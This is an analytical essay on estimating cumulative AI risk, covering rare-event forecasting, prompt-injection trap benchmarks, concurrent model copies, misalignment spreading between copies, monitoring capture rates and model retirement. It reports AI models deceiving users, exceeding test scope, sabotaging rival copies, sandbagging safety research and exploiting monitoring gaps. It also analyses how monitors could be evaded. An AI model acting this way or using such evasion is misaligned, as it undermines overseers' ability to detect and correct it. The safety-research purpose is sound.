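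Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful text, which is quick to compute but unrealistic. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned choices. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The unit of exposure in this test is a customised product instead of a query. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a model that picks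 the misaligned option on a questionnaire might not act that way when it has real tools.

The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as the developer used in the test. That assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the model or customers found new uses for it. Another problem is that going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, twice as many as in the experiments.

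OpenAI has since tested forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had with one model, had the next model write the next reply, and counted the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they measured the same rates in real conversations. The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations but measured at 35.2.

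That error came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without them, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, so in this case the change in what people asked reduced the forecast's accuracy only a little. But rates often varied more during one release than between successive releases. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation, but the variation is still a reason to doubt that a release has a single hazard per conversation.

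Direct counting cannot reliably detect very rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is about 10 percent, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations.

### When a few inputs carry most of the risk

If queries arrive at random from a fixed mix, the average hazard per query is enough to calculate the total risk correctly, even when nearly all the danger comes from a few queries. But a small test rarely measures that average correctly, and the mix differs between users.

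Suppose that one query in 10,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, and every other query has a one in a billion chance. The average is about one in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of including no dangerous queries. In that case, even if each query's risk were measured perfectly, the estimated average would be one in a billion, a thousand times too low. If the test included one dangerous query, the estimate would be about ten times too high.

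Suppose one customer's work makes every tenth query dangerous. That customer's chance of harm is one in 1,000 per query, which adds up to a 63 percent chance over 1,000 queries. The developer's average rate would put that chance at 0.1 percent.

Small changes in wording can produce differences of this size in real models. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, with none of the rewordings intended as a trick. Microsoft's model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19 percent chance with the rewording most likely to get one.

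Repeating a request also raises the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When they took only the model's most likely answer to each, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. After they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent had produced at least one harmful answer. Counting only distinct queries would miss that danger, because a request sent 10,000 times would count as one exposure.

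To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make a less safe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This technique, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than simple counting. It also let them forecast the worst cases among unseen queries using estimates of real harmful answers, whereas Jones and colleagues had mostly relied on fixed texts. The technique requires access to the model's weights.

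A hazard per query therefore has no meaning without a stated mix of queries. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make the mix explicit by generating prompts with a fixed, repeatable mathematical procedure. They looked for two wasteful behaviours, answers that run far too long and answers that repeat themselves. Their estimates for the same model changed substantially when they changed the source of the prompts. They warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

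### Estimating probabilities without seeing a failure

The methods so far need at least some failures, or a model altered to produce them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment theory nonprofit, wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe when nobody can find an input that would cause one. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. Billions of test projects might not include any that would make the assistant propose one.

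ARC proposes looking for structure inside the network. In its example, an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all unusually strong at once. If each is strong one time in 100, the chance that all 20 are is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to estimate by sampling. This figure holds only if the features are independent. If a single cause made all 20 strong together, the chance could be as high as one in 100.

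Early results were modest. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches on small language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the rare output, while the other approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates from it. Both beat simple sampling, but importance sampling worked better than the analysis of internal values that ARC hoped to develop.

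Two papers from 2026 report progress. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, again in small models. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. If one case in ten passes the first of six rising thresholds, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, then one in a million passes all six. Methods that search for a triggering input often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. This error is particularly bad for cumulative risk, because a hazard of zero stays zero over any number of uses.

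Parulekar and Liu's own method usually did best when they penalised high and low estimates about equally. But when they penalised low estimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. Someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe would probably rather overestimate it than underestimate it.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC (2026) calculate how the spread of possible inputs changes through each layer of the network, without running any inputs through it. With the same amount of computation, simple sampling could draw only 5,695 samples, too few to estimate the probability of events rarer than about one in 5,700. The new method had an error below 30 percent for events 100 times rarer than that.

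These networks were small and untrained, with random weights. The method has good guarantees only for such networks, and extending it to trained ones is an open problem, so it can't yet supply a hazard for a real AI model.

### All runs, or only those in which the danger arose

Even a well-measured rate depends on which runs go into the denominator, as the counts of Anthropic's security incidents showed. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) measured how much this matters by planting traps in simulated apps for email, payments and other everyday tasks. For example, a friend of the user might message the agent to say they want a different password from the one the user chose, or a record might contain a hidden instruction. The average success rate across 16 models fell from 69.5 percent without traps to 31.3 percent with all of them.

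Agents didn't always come across the traps, so Lia and Roy Dipta calculated two rates of agents falling for each of three traps. One rate covers all runs that contained the trap, and the other covers only the runs in which the agent had read it. Both rates are averages across the 16 models.

| Trap | Runs in which the agent read it | Failures among all runs | Failures among runs in which the agent read it |
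|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without authority asks for a change to the task | 77.4% | 37.1% | 46.2% |
| A record contains a hidden instruction | 56.0% | 10.2% | 19.5% |
| A text asks for a change in an app outside the task | 64.7% | 18.0% | 23.9% |

For hidden instructions, counting only the runs in which the agent opened the message nearly doubles the rate. The all-runs figure also includes runs in which the agent never opened the message, and counts them as resistance.

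The distinction also affects comparisons between models, because more capable agents came across more of the traps. Suppose two agents each obey a hidden instruction 20 percent of the time when they read it, but one reads it in 50 percent of its runs and the other in 90 percent. Across all runs, the first obeys it 10 percent of the time and the second 18 percent, so the more thorough agent looks more gullible. A developer who saw only those rates might try to retrain the second agent, but limiting what it reads would address the actual difference.

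An analyst can get a correct total from either rate by multiplying it by the matching count. The rate among exposed runs is easier to apply to real use, where traps are much rarer than in a benchmark that plants one in every run. If an agent reads a hidden instruction in one of every 10,000 real tasks, it will read 100 in a million tasks and, at the exposed-run rate of 19.5 percent, fail about 20 times. Multiplying a million tasks by the all-runs rate would give 102,000 failures.

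Both rates vary with conditions. Lia and Roy Dipta found that hidden instructions made agents fail 3.6 percent of the tasks they could otherwise complete when the instructions were in emails, and 24.3 percent when they were in text messages. The four kinds of trap in the study, tested separately, lowered success by amounts that summed to 67.3 percentage points. Used together, they lowered it by only 38.2 points, apparently because they often spoiled the same tasks. Adding up a separate hazard for each kind of trap would therefore have overstated the total.

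### Hours that are not equally dangerous

The main objection to counting use is that it treats an hour of trivial chat the same as an hour of privileged access to a company's servers. Suppose a model spends a million hours a year chatting, with a hazard of one in a trillion per hour, and 10,000 hours administering servers, with a hazard of one in 10 million per hour. The total risk for the year is about 0.1 percent, and 99.9 percent of that risk comes from server work, which makes up 1 percent of the hours.

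The average hazard is about one in a billion per hour, and anyone who used it to plan ahead would go badly wrong:

| Change in the following year | Forecast from the average hazard | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chat doubles | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Server work doubles | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The obvious remedy is to weight the hours, so that in this example an hour of server work counts as much as 100,000 hours of chat. Nobody knows the real weights, but people have proposed factors that should determine them.

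Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta's measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, multiplies the computation used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1. One is autonomy, including what tools the model can use and how long it can work alone. The other is reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. A model with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 gets a score equal to a tenth of its training computation.

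A model in a perfect sandbox has no reach, so its score would be zero. Mehta prevents this by setting a minimum reach for highly capable models, which makes sense because sandboxes sometimes fail. Mehta would also have a regulator recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes.

The measure has two drawbacks as a way of adding up risk. It contains no term for time, so a model used for a day scores the same as one used for a year. It also compares each model with the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. If a competitor's product doubled the maximum reach, every other model's reach factor would halve, even though none had become safer. Mehta wants the scale to change with the industry. That may suit a regulator comparing companies at one moment, but it makes scores from different years hard to add.

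Nagaraj and Lee suggest another formula from banking. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the chance of default, times the share it would lose, times the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, they multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", or how far the harm could spread. Unlike cumulative risk, expected harm adds up correctly even when exposures share a flaw. But the sum doesn't show whether the failures would come one at a time or all at once.

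Weights also go out of date, because people keep giving models new work. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) argues that risk is not a fixed property of a model and proposes estimating it continually during operation. The system predicts how an AI will interact with its surroundings, notes when its predictions are wrong, and updates separate risk estimates for the data, the hardware and the model. Each has a risk budget, and the system restricts any component whose risk gets too high. This might catch a gradual decline, but it would not detect a misaligned model that behaved as expected while waiting for an opportunity.

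*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) handles time more concretely, though it covers misuse by people rather than misalignment. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a developer keeps paying testers to break its safeguards after release and uses the results to put an upper limit on the risk one month ahead. If the forecast approaches the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access. The unit of exposure is then one month, which stands in for the time the developer needs to fix a problem.

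That argument assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. This is a reasonable assumption for misuse, because testers can imitate a human adversary, but for misalignment it is exactly what is in doubt.

### Why misbehaviour rates don't give catastrophe rates

At the rate Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, a billion conversations would contain about 352,000 cases of pretending to search while using the browser as a calculator. Estimating the chance of catastrophe from that count would require knowing what fraction of such deceptions are catastrophic. Nobody has observed a catastrophic one, so the fraction could be one in a trillion or zero.

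Careless errors and deliberate catastrophes may not belong on the same scale. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI to take by accident, and that a deceptive system would take them far more often because it would sometimes decide to. If so, training could remove nearly all of a model's careless errors without changing the chance of a deliberate catastrophe. Extrapolating from small failures to large ones, as Jones and colleagues do from weak queries to strong ones, works only if the same process produces both.

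Longer tasks also affect the risks of accidents and deliberate sabotage differently. Each extra action adds another chance of an accident, which becomes nearly certain over enough actions. A plan to sabotage a company, however, might require hundreds of actions that all go unnoticed. If monitoring has an independent 1 percent chance of catching each action, a plan of 500 actions has a 99.3 percent chance of being caught. A million short tasks and one long project with the same total number of actions could therefore carry very different risks of sabotage.

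Tests pose a further difficulty because models can often tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real users. It correctly identified at least 98.9 percent of the records from each group of standard tests, and mistook 5.4 percent of real conversations for tests. A model that behaves better when it expects scrutiny would show a misleadingly low hazard per action in those tests, however many actions they included.

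ARC still sees a possible use for rare-event estimates. Even a deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. Those mistakes might be too rare for any test to catch, but they would make catastrophic behaviour much more likely than in a harmless model. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of a thousand might still be accurate enough to distinguish the two. It would be evidence about version risk, even if it could not give a reliable hazard per hour.

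## Do simultaneous copies of one model count separately?

One copy running for a thousand hours and a thousand copies running for one hour each add up to the same number of instance-hours, but they aren't equally dangerous. A thousand copies can all act before anyone has reviewed what the first one did, and they may be able to pass files and messages to each other. They also give the developer many more chances to notice a problem.

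Simultaneous copies don't count separately toward version risk, because they run the same weights and share any flaw in them. How much they add to use risk depends partly on how often the flaw affects their behavior.

### Flaws that appear everywhere and flaws that need a trigger

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a specific computation a model performs in a given context. The same weights can therefore be misaligned in one conversation and well behaved in the next. Pervasive misalignment occurs over a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

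If misalignment is pervasive, extra copies make a dangerous model do harm sooner but don't affect whether a model is dangerous. In the earlier example, the version risk is 1 percent and the use risk is 1 in 10,000 per hour. A thousand copies accumulate 168,000 hours in a week, which would take a single copy about 19 years.

If a model is misaligned only in certain situations, running more copies also means that more of those situations are encountered. Suppose one situation in 100,000 triggers the misalignment and each copy encounters 100 new situations a day.

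| Copies running for a week | Pervasive flaw: cumulative risk | Context-dependent flaw: chance that some copy meets a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.81% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 99.9% |

A developer who tested this model in 10,000 situations would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding a trigger. With a thousand copies in use, someone would probably find one on the first day. But the number of different situations matters more than the number of copies. A thousand copies sorting one company's invoices may encounter fewer new situations than ten copies doing ten different jobs.

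A copy can also meet a trigger without doing serious harm. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic reasoned that the main danger comes from triggers that happen to coincide with good opportunities for harm, and it expected such coincidences to be rare. If one situation in 100,000 is a trigger and, independently, one in 10,000 offers a real opportunity, the two coincide once in a billion situations. A thousand copies would take about 27 years to encounter that many situations.

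That reassurance holds only if the trigger and the opportunity are unrelated. Mowshowitz objects that the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or the prospect of a large gain. If every real opportunity were a trigger, the thousand copies would meet ten triggers a day. A flaw that appears whenever the model believes it is in real use would be pervasive for customers, even though it would look context-dependent to testers.

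Anthropic considers undetected severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It is less confident in ruling out context-dependent misalignment, and acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. But it thinks it would likely prevent a catastrophe from context-dependent misalignment, and only "somewhat likely" prevent one from pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz doubts even "somewhat likely", because pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about has by definition already escaped detection.

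Some harms also need many copies. One of Anthropic's risk pathways is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does poor work on safety research. A single copy that spoils one experiment does little harm. If every copy did slightly worse work whenever the research might limit AI's power, a whole field's conclusions could become less reliable. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected that researchers' own checks would keep such sabotage from overturning the conclusions of a high-priority project or more than quadrupling the time a particular experiment takes.

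### How alike copies are in the same situation

Copies that face the same situation tend to do the same thing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes individual agents as "low variance". The researchers started 30 agents at the same moment and asked them to build a game together, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

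This similarity can make behaviour that is harmless in one agent harmful when many agents do it. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A test of one agent would probably not have revealed the problem, because a single agent has no others to compete with for a place.

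Copies don't behave identically, however, because models choose their words partly at random and small differences grow over a long task. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a single run would not have shown the behaviour 79 percent of the time, while ten independent runs would have shown it at least once about 90 percent of the time.

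For use risk, those nine runs have to count separately, because each could do its own damage.

### Misalignment that spreads between copies

The cases so far involve copies that don't affect one another. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how a model with largely benign motives could become widely dangerous after release, without any change to its weights. One copy adopts a harmful goal in some unusual context, and the goal then spreads to other copies through material they share.

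A goal could spread through several channels:

- Copies working on the same code may read comments or files that another copy left there, and continue the behaviour they find.
- Copies with internet access may read what other copies have posted.
- A copy that escapes supervision inside a company could secretly edit the instructions or memory files that other copies receive.
- It could also tamper with the servers that run the model and alter the other copies' internal activity directly.

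Redwood Research thinks an ambitious, long-term goal is especially likely to spread, because a copy that holds it gains from recruiting others to work towards it. Spreading a goal this way also requires less skill than deceiving developers throughout training, because the goal may not appear in testing at all, whereas a deceptive model has to hide an existing goal in most tests. Redwood Research considers spread the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developers, but still quite unlikely with current models, which are poor at stealth and long-term planning.

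Epidemiologists describe contagion with a reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. If each misaligned copy converts an average of 0.5 other copies before someone stops it, one original case leads to an average of two cases in total. At 0.9, it leads to an average of ten. At two, the chain in a simple random model has about an 80 percent chance of growing until the developer intervenes or no unaffected copies are left. Giving existing copies a shared memory can raise the reproduction number, but adding copies that work in isolation doesn't.

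Use risk is harder to measure before release if misalignment can spread between copies. If one copy in a million starts out misaligned and converts half the others, the hazard per hour could rise to hundreds of thousands of times its level at launch, even though the model version is the same.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview report argued that one copy could pass a complicated plan or a corrupting prompt to others only through text, in channels that employees or automated monitors watch. If such material reached hundreds of copies over a few days, someone would probably see it. The first attempt to spread it would probably also fail or be detected. Anthropic conceded that channels outside the company get less monitoring, but Mythos Preview was not widely deployed at the time.

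Redwood Research largely agrees with that assessment and found no comparable discussion in the documents that Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta published for particular models. Anthropic had used the same section heading in its February report. Redwood Research objects that the analysis had no visible effect on Anthropic's overall conclusions, in which Anthropic still treated the model's motives at launch as representative of its later motives. Redwood Research proposes adding spread as a separate risk pathway. It also warns against relying on the absence of past cases, since more capable models would be better at the skills that spread requires.

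The argument about monitored channels is weaker for simple plans, which identical copies might settle on without communicating. In Anthropic's multi-agent experiments, agents competing as sellers began to fix prices almost as soon as they had a private channel. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Sabotaging a laboratory takes much more coordination than matching a price, but a plan as simple as "do poor work on this kind of task" might not take much more.

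### What agents have done to each other

Milder cases of spread have already occurred. For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X, and Redwood Research treats this as a character trait that spread through the internet. Anthropic's August report describes a case in which agents spread reluctance to one another through a shared notebook. Reluctance is far less dangerous than sabotage, but sabotage could spread through a notebook in the same way.

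OpenAI's agents may have encouraged each other to misbehave when they attacked Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents reasoned they should continue the attack because their peers had already begun it. It is unclear how much the agents influenced each other, because they were unlikely to find their shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those who read it may have been more inclined to misbehave anyway. An experiment that showed the board to randomly chosen agents could separate the board's influence from this self-selection.

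Copies can also behave worse when they get in each other's way. After seeing such a conflict in real use, Anthropic set up an experiment in which three copies of one model, initially unaware of each other, had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

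Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of them, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos-class models often locked their rivals out before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make the agents more peaceful.

The copies had the same weights but clashed because of their instructions, so sharing weights doesn't guarantee that copies will cooperate. Multiplying one copy's hazard by the number of copies can therefore give too low a total, because a copy working alone has no rival to sabotage. Three copies form three pairs, but 30 form 435, so if every pair were equally likely to clash, ten times as many copies would bring 145 times as many clashes. Most copies never touch the same files, so the number that share a workspace matters more than the number running worldwide.

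### More attempts, more chances to catch one

Repeated attempts also make a misaligned model more likely to be caught. In its August report, Anthropic argues that it would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most reversible threats inside the company. It reasons that a model that tried to do harm would probably try more than once, and that many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. The monitors would probably catch at least one, and Anthropic would then find and undo the damage and prevent further attempts.

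Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 10 percent chance of ending in capture, and otherwise fails without anyone noticing. Suppose too that the developer stops every copy as soon as it catches one. Only success or capture can end the sequence, so with s for the chance of success and c for the chance of capture

chance of success before capture = s / (s + c)

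This gives 0.1 / 10.1, or about 1 percent, however many attempts the model would otherwise have made.

| Attempts the model would make | Chance of success with 10% detection | Chance of success with no detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.65% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 63% |

All these figures assume that the model is dangerous, so a version risk of 1 percent would make each of them a hundred times smaller. Even poor detection can make a large difference, as long as an attempt is much more likely to be caught than to succeed. If monitors caught only 1 percent of attempts, the limit would rise to 9 percent.

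The calculation also assumes that the attempts come one after another, which is not true of simultaneous copies. If a thousand copies each made one attempt in the same minute, the developer would catch about a hundred of them, but the chance that at least one succeeded would still be 63 percent. A delay in shutting the copies down has a similar effect. If they make another 100 attempts between the first capture and the shutdown, the chance of success rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. Anthropic's main form of monitoring reviews work after it is done, so it relies on being able to reverse whatever happened in the meantime.

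### Whether a model would try more than once

Anthropic's Mythos Preview report supports the first step of the argument with a calculation. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks at each one independently with probability p. Exactly one attack is most likely when p is 1/n. Even then, the chance of exactly one attack falls towards 37 percent as n grows, so the chance that the model attacks either never or at least twice rises towards 63 percent.

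But more than half of that 63 percent is the chance of never attacking. Once we know that the model attacked at least once, the chance that it did so only once is 58 percent. The result depends heavily on how many attacks the model would make on average:

| Average number of attacks | Chance of at least one | If there is at least one, chance that it is the only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 95% |
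| 1 | 63% | 58% |
| 3 | 95% | 16% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Anthropic's first step therefore holds for a model that attacks often, but not for one that attacks very rarely. Anthropic is right that a model would be unlikely to tune its attack rate so precisely, but a model could attack rarely without tuning its rate. Heavy use makes the step more likely to hold, because ten times as many copies in similar work bring ten times as many opportunities, which could move a model from the second row to the last.

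### How much the monitors would catch

The 10 percent chance of capture in the example is illustrative, but the design of Anthropic's system suggests how such a figure could arise. According to the August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, one monitor read a random 25 percent of potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents. A second stage discarded most of the alerts to remove false alarms, and researchers reviewed about 50 records a week. If the monitor flagged 80 percent of the attempts it read, and half of those survived the second stage, the chance of capture would be 10 percent.

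Anthropic sampled only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic involving tools. Under the same assumptions, the chance of capture would be 0.08 percent, slightly below the chance of success, and an attack would eventually succeed 56 percent of the time. Other monitors and employees would raise the chance of capture in both cases. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal agent use.

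Identical copies may also share a way of evading the monitors. In tests for the Mythos Preview report, a METR researcher's best attack strategy got past the monitors almost every time. The monitors caught 14 of 15 attacks that a model devised, even though the researcher had told it about that strategy in varying detail. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and the monitors normally catch 10 percent of attempts. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that the model finds a strategy that always evades the monitors, and that all its copies then use it. Over a thousand attempts, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is about 7 percent. Applying the average detection rate of 9 percent to every attempt would give 1.1 percent.

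A warning also has to reach someone who recognises it. Monitors flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster, but the second stage never passed the incidents on to researchers. Anthropic had not measured how well its investigations would catch a misaligned model after an alert. Mowshowitz also worries that a dangerous attempt might look much like the misbehaviour Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

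Independent checks on the August version of the argument are limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

### Irreversible acts, unmonitored use and waiting

Catching an attempt afterwards doesn't help if the first success can't be undone. A model that copied its weights to an outside computer might be impossible to recall. If a single attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, monitors that were certain to report it an hour later would not lower that risk. Anthropic therefore argues separately that it would probably prevent irreversible harm. For Mythos Preview, it called after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable against such acts, which leaves measures that block them beforehand. Mowshowitz is not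 convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying their weights to outside computers.

Unmonitored use weakens the argument only slightly if the gaps are random. Suppose that monitors miss a random tenth of all work and catch 10 percent of attempts in the rest. The average chance of catching an attempt is then 9 percent, and the chance of success rises only from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. If the attempts all fall in the unmonitored tenth, monitors catch none of them, and the chance of success over a thousand attempts is 63 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring.

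Harm can occur in a monitoring gap even without such planning. Anthropic's automated after-the-fact monitoring of Mythos Preview did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. Reinforcement learning had separate monitors, but Anthropic warned that these might miss rare dangerous actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the January break-in by a checkpoint of Opus 4.6 was discovered in August, while the company was assembling records to share with METR. The break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, during which any similar attempts could have continued.

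Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model might also decide it can't risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months after release. It considers this very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, because they aren't good enough at keeping secrets and some intermediate failure would probably have given a warning. It gave the record of those earlier models less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a larger step up in capability than earlier releases.

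Redwood Research points out that models without a good opportunity might not try at all, so attempts could cluster where they are most likely to work. An AI that cares only about its current task can't wait for a better opportunity and might take more risks. But for a patient model, the ratio in the formula could reverse. If it acts only when it has a 20 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of capture, it will succeed before it is caught about 95 percent of the time, given enough of these opportunities.

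More copies would shorten the wait. If an opening that good occurs once in 100,000 hours of work, a single copy would take about 11 years to meet one, and a thousand copies would take about four days.

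## How long do older models and open weights keep adding risk?

A misaligned model can wait for a good opportunity to act only while someone keeps running it. Retiring a model ends the risk from its use if every copy stops running. But developers usually withdraw a model in stages, over months or years, and nobody can withdraw open weights.

### How developers retire a model

Leading models typically stay in service for a year or two, and some last longer. The retirement dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, similar lists by OpenAI and Google Cloud, and Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). The dates apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

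| Model | Released | Retirement date | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | June 2023 | October 2026 | 3 years 4 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 2 years 1 month |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | May 2024 | May 2025 | 1 year |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 1 year |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 1 year 4 months |

Before retiring a model, Anthropic "deprecates" it, which means the model still works but has a recommended replacement and usually a retirement date. Customers get at least 60 days' notice before retirement, after which their requests fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Without that exception, a model with a dangerous flaw would add six more months of exposure.

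Retiring one model can end the use of many variants. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions customers fine-tuned from it, so it doesn't need to know how many there are or what they do.

Software often outlasts the model it uses. Google offers names that always point to the latest stable model in a line, so an application can switch to new weights without its owner changing anything. The old model's version risk then no longer applies to that application, but the new model has all the permissions the old one had.

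### Retired models that still run

GPT-4o shows how many endings one model can have. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it spent 641 days in ChatGPT, from May 2024 to February 2026. Other forms of access lasted longer:

| Where people could use GPT-4o | End date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for most users | 13 February 2026 |
| API, the version that followed ChatGPT's | 17 February 2026 |
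| Custom versions of ChatGPT belonging to business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| API, original version from May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| API, versions from August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

GPT-4o's service lasts 1.8 years if we count only ChatGPT, or 2.7 years if we count until the last API version closes. It might last longer, because OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

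Closely related models can also stay in use after a model is retired. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the voice mode. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the voice mode used a similar base model. If GPT-4o had a flaw from its original training, the voice model might have had it too.

Use of a model usually shrinks long before all access to it ends. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, only 0.1 percent of users were choosing it each day. In a service with 500 million daily users, that would still be 500,000 people. But a count of model-years would give a year of such low use the same weight as a year when GPT-4o was the default.

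Other companies may keep a model running too. Amazon's Bedrock service and part of Google's cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so Anthropic's dates don't apply there.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers found the model especially compelling. Anthropic would ideally keep every model available, but the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. If that cost fell, more old models might come back.

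### Users who resisted GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model less than 24 hours later, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*. GPT-4o then remained an option for about six more months. When OpenAI announced the second removal, a petition against it passed 20,000 signatures.

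Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts and has not finished checking its reliability. Campaigners are also more likely to use the hashtag, so the percentages don't describe GPT-4o's users in general. An earlier study of the August protest, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found signs of attachment in 27 percent of 1,482 posts.

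A critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that it led them to resist its retirement. None of this shows that the model was trying to stay in service, but a developer that wanted to withdraw a dangerous model might face the same opposition, especially if users couldn't see the danger.

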